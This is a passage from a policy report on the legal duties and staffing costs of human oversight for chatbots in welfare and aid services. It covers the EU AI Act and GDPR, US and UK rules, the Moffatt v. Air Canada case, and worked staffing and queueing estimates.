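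Users must get the notice by their first interaction. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases, but expects reminders where users are vulnerable or the subject is riskier, such as health advice, legal help or complaints. A chatbot that answers questions about blocked food cards could well need reminders. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities enforce Article 50 itself, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

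Providers need not give the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are talking to a chatbot. Providers have to judge this by the people likely to use the service. The Commission wants the exception read narrowly, and a chatbot for newly arrived refugees would be unlikely to qualify.

Under the guidelines, a service need not disclose that answers are AI-generated if staff have properly reviewed and sent them and are the user's main contacts. A Signpost moderator in Greece who checks and sends a draft would probably meet this condition, but an AI agent answering users there on its own would not, even if staff could step in. If a chatbot takes the opening question and a person then takes over, the duty to disclose still applies to the chatbot's part, according to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*.

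The Commission defines human review of published text as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge. It does not define proper review of chat messages, which a different part of Article 50 covers. If authorities applied the same standard to chat, a moderator who approved drafts with a quick click would not meet it. The service would then have to notify users as well as check drafts more carefully.

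### Decisions without a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision. When the basis is a law, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards.

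Article 22 would apply if the eligibility chatbot removed the refugee from the list by itself, but not if a caseworker studied her file and then decided. It is harder to say whether Article 22 applies when a caseworker accepts almost every recommendation. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's recommendation might count as the decision even though a caseworker signed it.

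Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against fully automated decisions. A chatbot that only gives information makes no decision in this sense, even when its answer does harm. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave the GDPR's protections in place, so Article 22 already applies, while Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are still pending.

| EU duty | Information chatbot | Eligibility chatbot | Applies from |
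|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: safeguards for solely automated decisions | No | Yes, if no person has a real influence | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4: support staff in learning about AI | Yes, if it is an AI system | Yes | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1): tell users they are dealing with AI | Yes, if it is an AI system | Yes, if applicants talk to it | 2 August 2026 |
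| AI Act, Article 14: design for effective oversight | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26: competent and supported overseers | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

### Federal agencies in the United States

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classes AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A chatbot that assesses eligibility would probably qualify, but one that only gives information normally would not, because the agency doesn't base decisions on its answers.

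Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must ensure suitable human oversight and, where feasible, a fail-safe that limits harm. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to comply. After that, they had to stop using systems that did not comply unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

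The previous administration's memorandum, M-24-10, also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of some AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human alternative. M-25-21 dropped this requirement, so the refugee could ask for a person after a bad decision but could not insist on one from the start.

The memorandum does not bind the states, which run the SNAP food programme. Households that lose SNAP benefits can still request a hearing under rules that long predate chatbots, whether a computer or a clerk made the mistake.

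Some members of Congress want a general right to reach a person. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require businesses to disclose when they use AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a human agent in the United States on request. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee. As introduced, the bill applies to companies, so it would do little for someone who can't reach a person through a government benefits chatbot.

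### The United Kingdom's transparency records

British central government departments must publish a record of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The requirement is government policy rather than an act of Parliament. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them. Both chatbots would therefore need a record if a department ran them. GOV.UK Chat has one because it interacts with the public, although it makes no decisions. Departments have to describe how people review the tool's output, how those reviewers are trained and how the public can appeal. A record can show the public that oversight is weak, but a department meets the standard by publishing it, even if the oversight is poor.

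The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. It says that when a chatbot has to reply immediately, nobody can read its answers before users do, so departments should test the system thoroughly before launch and check it regularly afterwards. This guidance allows staff to review an information chatbot's answers after they are sent, but it doesn't specify a sample size or error rate.

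The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. It allows more solely automated decisions than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a caseworker's routine click may not exempt it from these rules.

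### Moffatt v. Air Canada

People who act on wrong information may still be able to claim compensation, as a Canadian case shows. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page that correctly ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and was refused.

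In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that Air Canada's chatbot was part of its website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

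The airline also pointed out that the link led to a page with the correct information. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. This weakens the defence that users could have checked the source, though a court might decide differently if every answer came with a clear warning, as in some government chatbots.

The refugee would find it harder to win than Moffatt did. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. Moffatt was a paying customer with a screenshot and a loss that was easy to calculate. The refugee would have to show that the agency owed her a duty of care, that she relied on the chatbot's answer and probably that her late appeal would have succeeded. If the service keeps no record of conversations and she has lost her phone, she may be unable to prove what the chatbot told her.

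### Aid agencies and legal immunity

The United Nations adopted its *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* in 2022. Under these principles, UN organisations should guarantee human oversight and be able to override a system's decisions. As a rule, they must not let AI make decisions that affect fundamental rights. They should also tell people when AI informs a decision about their rights, and make sure that a person or organisation is always accountable. The principles were meant for decisions such as removing a household's food aid, and give much less guidance on a chatbot that misstates a deadline.

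No single AI rule binds all the separate organisations in the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. The 2024 AI policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commits it to cautious, human-centred use of the technology. The ICRC's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* advises aid organisations to respect people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, a right similar to the one in Article 22.

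An agency's managers, governing body and auditors can enforce such policies, and donors can make funding conditional on them. People who use the chatbot generally cannot sue over a breach. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity. The ICRC has similar protection in many countries through agreements with their governments. If a UN agency's chatbot told the refugee that she had thirty days to appeal when she had fourteen, a national court would normally refuse to hear her claim, even if the facts were as clear as in Moffatt's case.

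Immunity is useful because it prevents a hostile government from using its courts to stop aid or seize records about refugees. The convention also requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private-law disputes, but claimants may not get access to them. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN declined to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts upheld its immunity.

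Most charities and national Red Cross societies have no such immunity. If a local charity runs the chatbot for a UN agency, the refugee might be able to sue the charity but not the agency that designed the service. A complaints desk would probably help her more than a court. The agency could promise to accept late appeals from anyone its chatbot had misinformed, and keep records of conversations long enough for people to prove they were misinformed. That would cost little if such errors were rare.

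### Kinds of chatbot and numbers of staff

Some of these rules depend on how a chatbot produces its answers. The European Commission excludes rule-based quick message answers from its definition of an AI system, so a simple menu chatbot needs no notice under Article 50. But other rule-based programs may not be exempt. The 2026 amendments list expert and knowledge-based systems as a type of AI for the bodies that will test high-risk systems, and a program that applies hundreds of eligibility rules might be one of these systems.

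It is less clear whether the guidelines cover keyword chatbots. One that uses a trained classifier would probably count as an AI system, and the guidelines cover chatbots in general. But they exclude AI that searches for and retrieves information without generating or changing it, which is close to what a keyword chatbot does when it picks a prewritten answer. Adding one sentence to the greeting is easier than settling the question.

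Providers of generative chatbots must also mark the generated text in a form that software can detect. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. In the United States, memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, adds conditions for buying large language models, including a way for users to report unacceptable output. Neither rule requires anyone to check whether a chatbot's answer about food cards is correct.

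The rules on decisions depend far less on the technology. Article 22 would also apply if a simple menu removed the refugee from the list. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, and the tribunal held the airline liable without knowing what kind of chatbot it was.

None of these laws and policies sets a number of staff for overseeing a chatbot. The AI Act's only headcount, in Article 14, requires at least two people to separately confirm a match by certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A welfare office with an eligibility chatbot has to work out for itself how many overseers it needs.

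Article 26 of the AI Act may limit how thinly an office can spread the staff who oversee AI. A caseworker who has to approve 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, with no breaks. If reading a file takes ten minutes, an inspector could reasonably conclude that the caseworker lacks the "necessary support", however well trained they are. The Act imposes no comparable duty for an information chatbot. The European Union has also softened the duty to train staff, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

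## How many staff oversight needs and what it costs

An agency can estimate how many staff it needs to oversee a chatbot from the number of messages and the time staff spend on each. This estimate is a minimum, because some of the work does not depend on how many messages arrive, and staff need spare time to answer quickly.

### What the agency pays for

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Approving drafts | Each message |
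| Reviewing answers after sending | Each answer in the sample |
| Handling escalated cases | Each case, and its difficulty |
| Messaging fees and use of the language model | Each message |
| Writing, updating and translating content | Fixed for a given number of subjects and languages |
| Technical upkeep and testing | Mostly fixed |
| Supervision | Size of the team, in steps |
| Training | New staff and new rules |
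| Care for staff who read distressing messages | Size of the team, and the kind of case |

*Hotline in a Box*, a toolkit for aid organisations, lists chatbots alongside hotlines and help desks as channels that need their own staff and management. It recommends having a guardian to prevent abuse of the chatbot and setting rules for passing conversations to a person. It describes chatbots as suitable only for long crises because they take time to train.

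Moderators also depend on colleagues whose work message counts don't include. Signpost tells its moderators to stay in contact with the editorial team throughout a shift, partly to get legal support on difficult questions. If moderators work at night, an editor may have to be on call too.

Reading about violence, hunger and illness all day is hard on moderators. An hour a week of counselling or discussion with a supervisor would take about 4% of a moderator's productive time. A chatbot may increase the strain on each moderator, because it answers routine questions, such as those about opening hours, and leaves them the distressing ones.

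### A first estimate

The work that grows with messages follows a simple formula:

staff = messages × share needing a person × handling time ÷ productive minutes per employee

The result is in full-time equivalents. Productive minutes are the minutes an employee can spend on messages. Someone with a 40-hour week has about 173 working hours a month, but leave, illness, training, meetings and breaks might reduce that to 110 hours, or 6,600 minutes.

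Suppose an agency receives 30,000 questions a month, and staff need six minutes to answer one themselves. If staff instead approve the chatbot's drafts before sending them, each answer takes 3.5 minutes of their time, as in the earlier example where 75% of drafts were usable. All these numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Staff minutes a month | Full-time equivalents | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
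| Staff answer every question | 30,000 × 6 = 180,000 | 27.3 | Nobody checks the staff's own answers |
| Staff approve every draft | 30,000 × 3.5 = 105,000 | 15.9 | Moderators who rely on the draft miss some faults |
| Rule-based chatbot passes 20% of questions to staff | 6,000 × 6 = 36,000 | 5.5 | Nobody checks whether the other 24,000 answers fitted the question |
| Generative chatbot; staff sample 5% of answers and take over 10% of questions | 1,500 × 2 + 3,000 × 6 = 21,000 | 3.2 | Staff never read at least 25,500 of the answers |

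The generative chatbot needs the fewest staff mainly because staff read little of what it writes. How much that matters depends on the quality of the drafts. Suppose 95% are usable, reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, and a review still takes two minutes and a repair six. Approving every draft would then take about ten full-time equivalents, and about 300 faulty answers a month would reach users. If the chatbot sent the same drafts directly and staff took over 10% of the questions, 1,350 of the other 27,000 answers a month would be faulty.

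In this example, approval prevents 1,050 faulty answers a month and takes 46,200 more staff minutes, or 44 minutes for each faulty answer prevented. That is little time if the answer would have made a family miss an appeal and lose its food money, but a lot if it only gave the wrong closing time for a shop. An agency could require staff approval only for answers to questions about appeals, provided its software can identify those questions.

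### Adding the fixed work

The next table adds invented amounts of fixed work, in full-time equivalents. A rule-based chatbot needs the most writing, and a generative one needs more technical upkeep and testing. Supervision, training and care depend on the size of the team, so at 3,000 questions a month they take half a full-time equivalent in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Messages | Content and translation | Upkeep and testing | Supervision, training and care | Total at 30,000 questions | Total at 3,000 questions |
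|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff answer every question | 27.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 31.8 | 4.7 |
| Staff approve every draft | 15.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| Rule-based chatbot | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Generative chatbot with sampling | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

At 30,000 questions a month, answering everything by hand takes more than eight times as much message work as using the generative chatbot, but only about four times as many staff in total. At 3,000 questions, the chatbot loses most of this advantage. Having staff approve its drafts takes slightly more staff than working without a chatbot, because content, upkeep and testing take more time than the drafts save. A small charity with a few thousand questions a month may do better to share a chatbot with other organisations or do without one.

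Testing before launch can be a large job. The Government Digital Service scored more than a thousand answers in its web pilot, reviewed 2,135 questions from survey respondents, and held 30 hours of video interviews and observations, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government*.

### When only the hard questions are left

The weakest input in the estimate is probably the six minutes allowed for each escalated case. If a chatbot answers the easy questions, the ones it passes to staff will take longer than the old average. At 15 minutes each, message work rises from 3.2 to 7.3 full-time equivalents for the generative chatbot and from 5.5 to 13.6 for the rule-based one. Message work also rises if the generative chatbot passes on more questions. At 20% instead of 10%, and six minutes each, it takes 5.9 full-time equivalents, more than the 5.5 for the rule-based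 one.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), moved simple business to its website and app so that it would need fewer advisers. *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but the average call took 21% longer, at 13 minutes 48 seconds. Their total time on calls so fell by only 6% (0.78 × 1.21 = 0.94).

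The National Audit Office suggests three possible reasons for the longer calls: more of the simple questions had moved online, advisers may have become less efficient, and callers who finally got through may have raised several problems at once. The figures do not separate these, so they cannot show how much longer calls become when a chatbot handles the simple questions. They do show that an agency should not count on a one-fifth drop in calls to save a fifth of its staff time.

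The British government hopes GOV.UK Chat will relieve its call centres, some of which take around 100,000 calls a day. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* refers to research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. Even if it did, advisers could save well under half their time if the chatbot took the shorter calls. For example, if calls averaged 14 minutes and the half that moved to the chatbot had taken eight minutes each, the remaining calls would average 20 minutes and advisers would save only 29% of their time.

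Some of those callers would ring anyway. The National Audit Office tested HMRC's earlier digital assistant and found that about half of the sampled queries would still have needed an adviser. In HMRC's 2022 survey of individuals, 69% of those who had used both telephone and online services said they had rung because they could not resolve the matter online.

### Why a fully busy team has a queue

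In the basic formula, a free hour on Thursday afternoon can cover an hour of work that arrives on Monday morning. That is acceptable for messages that can wait a few days. If people need an answer during the chat, the agency must have someone free when they write.

Planners usually estimate waiting with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It starts from the *traffic*, *A*, which is the number of cases per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. As KrispCall's *Erlang C Staffing Calculator* explains, one unit of traffic (an erlang) is enough work to keep one person continuously busy. With *N* people on duty, the chance that a user has to wait is

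*X* ÷ (*S* + *X*),

where

*X* = (*A*ᴺ ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *A*)

and *S* is the sum of *A*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. The exclamation mark means multiplying all whole numbers up to that one, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

Suppose 20 cases arrive in an hour and each takes six minutes, or a tenth of an hour. The traffic is 20 × 0.1 = 2 erlangs. With three people on duty, *X* = (8 ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ 1 = 4 and *S* = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the chance that a case has to wait is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. With four people, the chance falls to 17%.

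| People on duty | Users who have to wait | Average wait for those users | Share of time staff are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nearly all; the queue keeps growing | No stable average | 100% |
| 3 | 44% | 6 minutes | 67% |
| 4 | 17% | 3 minutes | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 2 minutes | 40% |

If a manager cut a team of four to two because they were busy only half the time, the remaining two would have to work without a pause to finish the cases. A quiet quarter of an hour would put them behind, because they can't answer people who have not written yet.

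For a desk open 40 hours a week, the basic formula gives just over three full-time equivalents for this workload. But after leave, training and breaks, three employees provide only about two people on duty at a time. Keeping three on duty takes 4.7 employees, and keeping four takes 6.3.

Dividing moderators by language increases waiting. If the 20 cases per hour are spread evenly across five languages with one moderator each, 40% of users have to wait, and those users wait ten minutes on average. If all five moderators spoke all five languages, only 6% would wait. An agency that serves speakers of Dari, Pashto and Urdu can therefore gain more from a moderator who reads two of these languages than it would expect from the message count alone.

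Erlang C assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, that nobody gives up waiting, and that each staff member handles one case at a time. Real users do give up, and a moderator can keep several text chats open if users reply slowly. Demand also varies. According to Call Centre Helper's *How to Calculate Staffing in a Contact Centre*, Monday is typically the busiest day, and planners should break the day into hours or half-hours. An agency that stops food cards on the first of the month should also expect a peak that day.

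### Staffing one seat day and night

A month has about 730 hours. If an employee can be on duty for about 120 of them, keeping one seat filled at all times takes about six employees (730 ÷ 120 = 6.1). The 120 hours are slightly more than the 110 productive hours used above because someone on a quiet night shift can do paperwork at the desk and still be available. With 110 hours, the agency would need between six and seven employees.

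The generative chatbot in the earlier example needed 3.2 full-time equivalents for its messages, a team too small to keep one person on duty around the clock. The chatbot would still answer at night, but a user who needed a person would have to wait for the office to open.

A service that opens only in office hours needs staff for 173 of the 730 hours in a month. Nights and weekends therefore account for more than three-quarters of the cost of a seat staffed around the clock, or about 4.6 employees. If four agencies shared the night and weekend cover, each would pay for little more than one extra employee. They would have to agree on who may see the conversations and which agency follows up a case.

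Six employees is also too few if one resigns. In APCO's *Staffing Workbook* (2005), a guide for emergency call centres in the United States, about 40% of managers of large centres said they hired extra people to cover turnover and unexpected absence. Many government bodies discouraged the practice, but centres that hired extra people were more likely to be fully staffed and kept their employees longer. Better-funded centres may have been able both to hire extra people and to keep their employees, so the comparison does not prove that extra hiring improves retention.

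### "Double work"

Several practitioners in the IFRC study said chatbots created "double work". Staff read transcripts to check that people had received what they needed, filled in missing details and copied information between systems. One organisation gave up chatbots and returned to forms and surveys because of this extra work and doubts about the quality of the answers.

In a rough calculation, such tasks raise the staff needed from 5.5 to 9.5 full-time equivalents if staff spend half a minute scanning each of the 30,000 conversations with the rule-based chatbot and two minutes copying details from each of the 6,000 it passes on. This is still far less work than answering every question, but a budget based on 5.5 would be much too low.

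At another organisation in the study, staff did save time after the chatbot had been extensively tested and integrated with their other work. They spent less of the day on repetitive questions and more on complex cases. The two experiences are compatible because an organisation has to pay someone to do the copying only if its chatbot is a separate tool that can't write straight into the case system.

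The interviewees also listed costs that organisations often underestimate:

- translation, adaptation to local culture and good scripts in local languages
- alternatives to text for people who have difficulty reading
- staff training and developers' services
- data protection assessments and policies
- data processing and storage as the number of users grows
- maintenance after the launch, including messaging fees once a free offer ends

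They found it harder to raise money for maintenance than for the initial project. They also wanted one person inside the organisation to connect the engineers with the communications and programme teams. That person's salary is easy to overlook when an outside company builds the chatbot.

The United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR) ran into the staffing problem in Jordan in about 2017, when its call centre had 14 agents and handled thousands of calls a day. Even 2,000 calls would have meant 143 per agent, or little more than three minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, though an automated phone menu presumably dealt with some of them. Facebook paid for a small chatbot pilot, and the call-centre team welcomed the idea, but UNHCR dropped the chatbot after tests revealed too many problems. In its own review, UNHCR admitted that it had not worked out in advance how the project would fit into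 local staff's schedules and budgets. Staff this busy have little time to test a tool, even if it might later reduce their workload.

### Published budgets

Few published figures separate oversight from the rest of a service, so they are useful mainly as a rough check on an agency's own estimate. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC's customer service cost £881 million in 2022-23 and had 21,282 full-time equivalent staff at the end of that year. That is about £41,400 per full-time equivalent, including costs other than salaries.

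The costs below are calculated from this figure for the invented service with 30,000 questions a month. They include fixed work but not software or messaging fees.

| Arrangement | Staff cost a year | Staff cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answer every question | £1.3 million | £3.65 |
| Staff approve every draft | £870,000 | £2.40 |
| Rule-based chatbot | £370,000 | £1.03 |
| Generative chatbot with sampling | £300,000 | £0.83 |

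An aid agency in Jordan or Kenya would pay different salaries, but the cost ratios between the arrangements would not change if all its staff cost about the same. The ratios would change if the agency had to replace moderators on local pay with expensive engineers. With the values in the table, the generative chatbot costs about £70,000 a year less than the rule-based one, so one more engineer could use up most of the difference.

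Britain's Department for Work and Pensions capped a contract to improve its benefits phone lines at £23.4 million including tax, more than double its earlier estimate of £10.8 million. TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* reports that callers are to explain their problem in their own words, and that the system will route them to the right person or offer self-service. The contract was due to start in July 2026 and run for four years, with a possible extension to six.

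TechRadar also cites an estimate that 31.6 million minutes of calls to the department were avoidable in 2022-23. At 6,600 productive minutes per employee each month, that is the work of about 400 employees, who would cost £16.5 million a year at HMRC's average. To pay for itself, the system would have to prevent between a quarter and a third of those minutes every year, depending on whether the £23.4 million covers six years or four. That may be achievable, but the calculation leaves out any calls that the system sends to the wrong place.

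New York's MyCity chatbot shows how low use raises the cost per question. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and The Markup could not establish what the upkeep cost. People asked about 1,100 questions a month in the summer of 2025. If that was typical of the roughly 28 months the chatbot was online, construction alone cost about $19 per question, compared with roughly £7.30 in grant money per request to SOLIS Bot. The $19 figure is only a rough estimate, because use may have been higher in other months.

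The chatbot was a small part of the MyCity project, on which New York City had spent more than $100 million by October 2025. According to the city's Comptroller, the city had meant to build the system with its own employees but hired about 50 outside suppliers because it lacked staff. The city's later budget plan included 24 new full-time employees to replace 16 consultants. An organisation that saves on permanent staff at the start may have to hire them later, after also paying for consultants.

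Governments, like charities, have difficulty paying for upkeep. The UK government's *State of digital government review* reports that many officials find it easier to get money for building systems than for running them. In central government's 2021 budget round, running costs made up less than half of the money for digital services and data, compared with 78% in a group of similar organisations. Paying staff to read a chatbot's answers is a running cost, so a service may have money for a new chatbot but not for overseeing it.

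The UK government's *Digital Efficiency Report* estimated in 2012 that, for some services, the average telephone transaction cost almost 20 times as much as a digital one. These averages do not show how much is saved when one more person uses the website instead of the telephone, because the telephone service still has to pay for supervisors and systems and handle the hardest calls.

In *Government may need to rethink its search area*, Bolton and Ainsley (2026) argued that automating contact with the public brings fewer improvements than departments expect, and that back-office work offers more. They are consultants who advise on such services, so they have an interest in what departments choose to automate. The aid organisation Mercy Corps, for example, uses Claude, a language model, in its back office to translate, label and grade feedback from the people it serves. Anthropic, which sells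 Claude, reports that the analysis now takes about an hour instead of a week. But Claude's severity grades matched those of trained staff only 75% of the time, so someone still has to look for serious complaints that it has graded as minor.

### Signpost before and after the aid cuts

Signpost is the best-documented case of an aid programme that grew by hiring people to answer questions. Heller, its director, says it grew from three employees in 2020 to more than 300 within a few years, working in 30 countries and 25 languages. Its staff held 500,000 individual consultations, and 20 million people used its information. When Signpost announced its AI prototyping lab, it reported more than 400 staff. The higher number may include employees of partner organisations, because several aid groups run Signpost together.

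By May 2023, staff had responded directly to 142,000 of Signpost's 8.2 million users, or less than 2%, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Signpost Program Overview* (2023). The rest used articles, maps and social media posts. In some places, a chatbot pointed people to information before a moderator took over.

Heller does not say how many employees were moderators or how long a consultation took. If the workforce had averaged 150 over five years, each employee would have held about three consultations per working day. Someone answering questions full-time, at six minutes each, could handle about 50 a day. Many of the employees must have done other work, such as writing and checking articles, and the consultations were probably long. Heller describes them as digital social work, and his examples include a survivor of violence and a family looking for treatment for a malnourished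 child. An agency with similar cases should allow more than six minutes per consultation.

In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, its aid agency, and European governments moved money from aid to defence. Signpost lost funding, and when its technical team merged with another, Heller had to let go of the team he had built. Other parts of the International Rescue Committee increasingly wanted AI tools, while the money to support those tools ran short.

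He does not say how many moderators left or whether the number of answers staff checked changed. In 2026 the International Rescue Committee reported much shorter response times but gave no staff numbers. The cuts reduced the money for staff and may have made direct answers by AI agents more attractive, but they do not prove that Signpost now checks less than it should.

### Who bears the cost when staff are cut

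When an agency cuts posts, somebody else has to do the work or users go without. The remaining moderators are usually the first to notice. If an agency that needs 16 moderators to approve 30,000 drafts a month keeps only 12, each draft gets 2.6 minutes instead of 3.5. In the earlier example of missed faults, the reviewers who averaged 2.6 minutes a draft caught only 40% of the faulty ones. The agency's figures would show only that fewer people were producing the same number of answers.

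Some overworked staff may also use their own AI tools. A survey of more than 2,500 humanitarian workers found that many used AI individually, while few organisations had formally adopted it. Hall, Johnson and Parkinson (2025), who led the research, found people reluctant to discuss it openly, perhaps because of the funding cuts and job losses at the time. If a moderator quietly drafts answers with a public chatbot, nobody has budgeted for the staff time needed to oversee that use.

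Agencies can also move the work to partners and contractors. UNHCR advises its offices to handle a surge in calls by reassigning field staff and asking partners and outside companies to take on more. In Ukraine, the local organisation Donbas SOS has coordinated UNHCR's hotline since 2019. A local partner may know the language and the services better than the agency does. But if the contract pays per answer, the partner has little reason to spend 20 minutes on a difficult case, and it can easily save money by cutting training and counselling.

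Some staff continue without pay. ReliefWeb reports that after the American aid cuts, several established organisations in Vietnam lost 50% to 60% of their funding, and some organisations there or elsewhere in Southeast Asia moved employees to volunteer positions. The same could happen to chatbot moderators, although these organisations were not chatbot services. A volunteer takes as long as an employee to check an answer, and an agency can hardly require volunteers to work every Sunday night.

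The work may also fall to organisations that had no part in the decision. In 2023 HMRC closed its self-assessment helpline for three months, which released 350 staff for other tasks. According to the National Audit Office, some tax advice organisations then faced more demand, and HMRC had given them little notice. If a government chatbot cannot transfer people to an adviser, they could turn to Citizens Advice, which would lengthen the charity's queue while reducing the department's cost per question.

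The largest measured burden falls on users, who wait longer for help. Taxpayers and their agents spent 7.0 million hours waiting to speak to an HMRC adviser in 2022-23, up from 3.2 million in 2019-20, while advisers' time on calls fell from 5.0 to 4.7 million hours. Waiting time therefore rose by more than 12 hours for each hour that advisers' call time fell. Staff cuts and longer calls both contributed to the increase. HMRC's budget does not include the extra time the public spent waiting.

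Waiting times exclude callers who never reach the queue. HMRC deflected nearly a third of calls in most of 2023-24, sometimes by playing a message about its website and hanging up, and it did not know how many of those callers succeeded online. DWP answered 66% of calls in 2023-24 when the total includes blocked and deflected calls, and The Stack reports that DWP had not researched why callers gave up.

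Poor service can also create more work. HMRC estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023-24 resulted from its own mistakes and delays, people asking about progress, or customers' errors. If the refugee with the blocked food card gets no reply, she may write twice more and then visit the office. Staff then have three extra contacts to handle, which delays their replies to other people.
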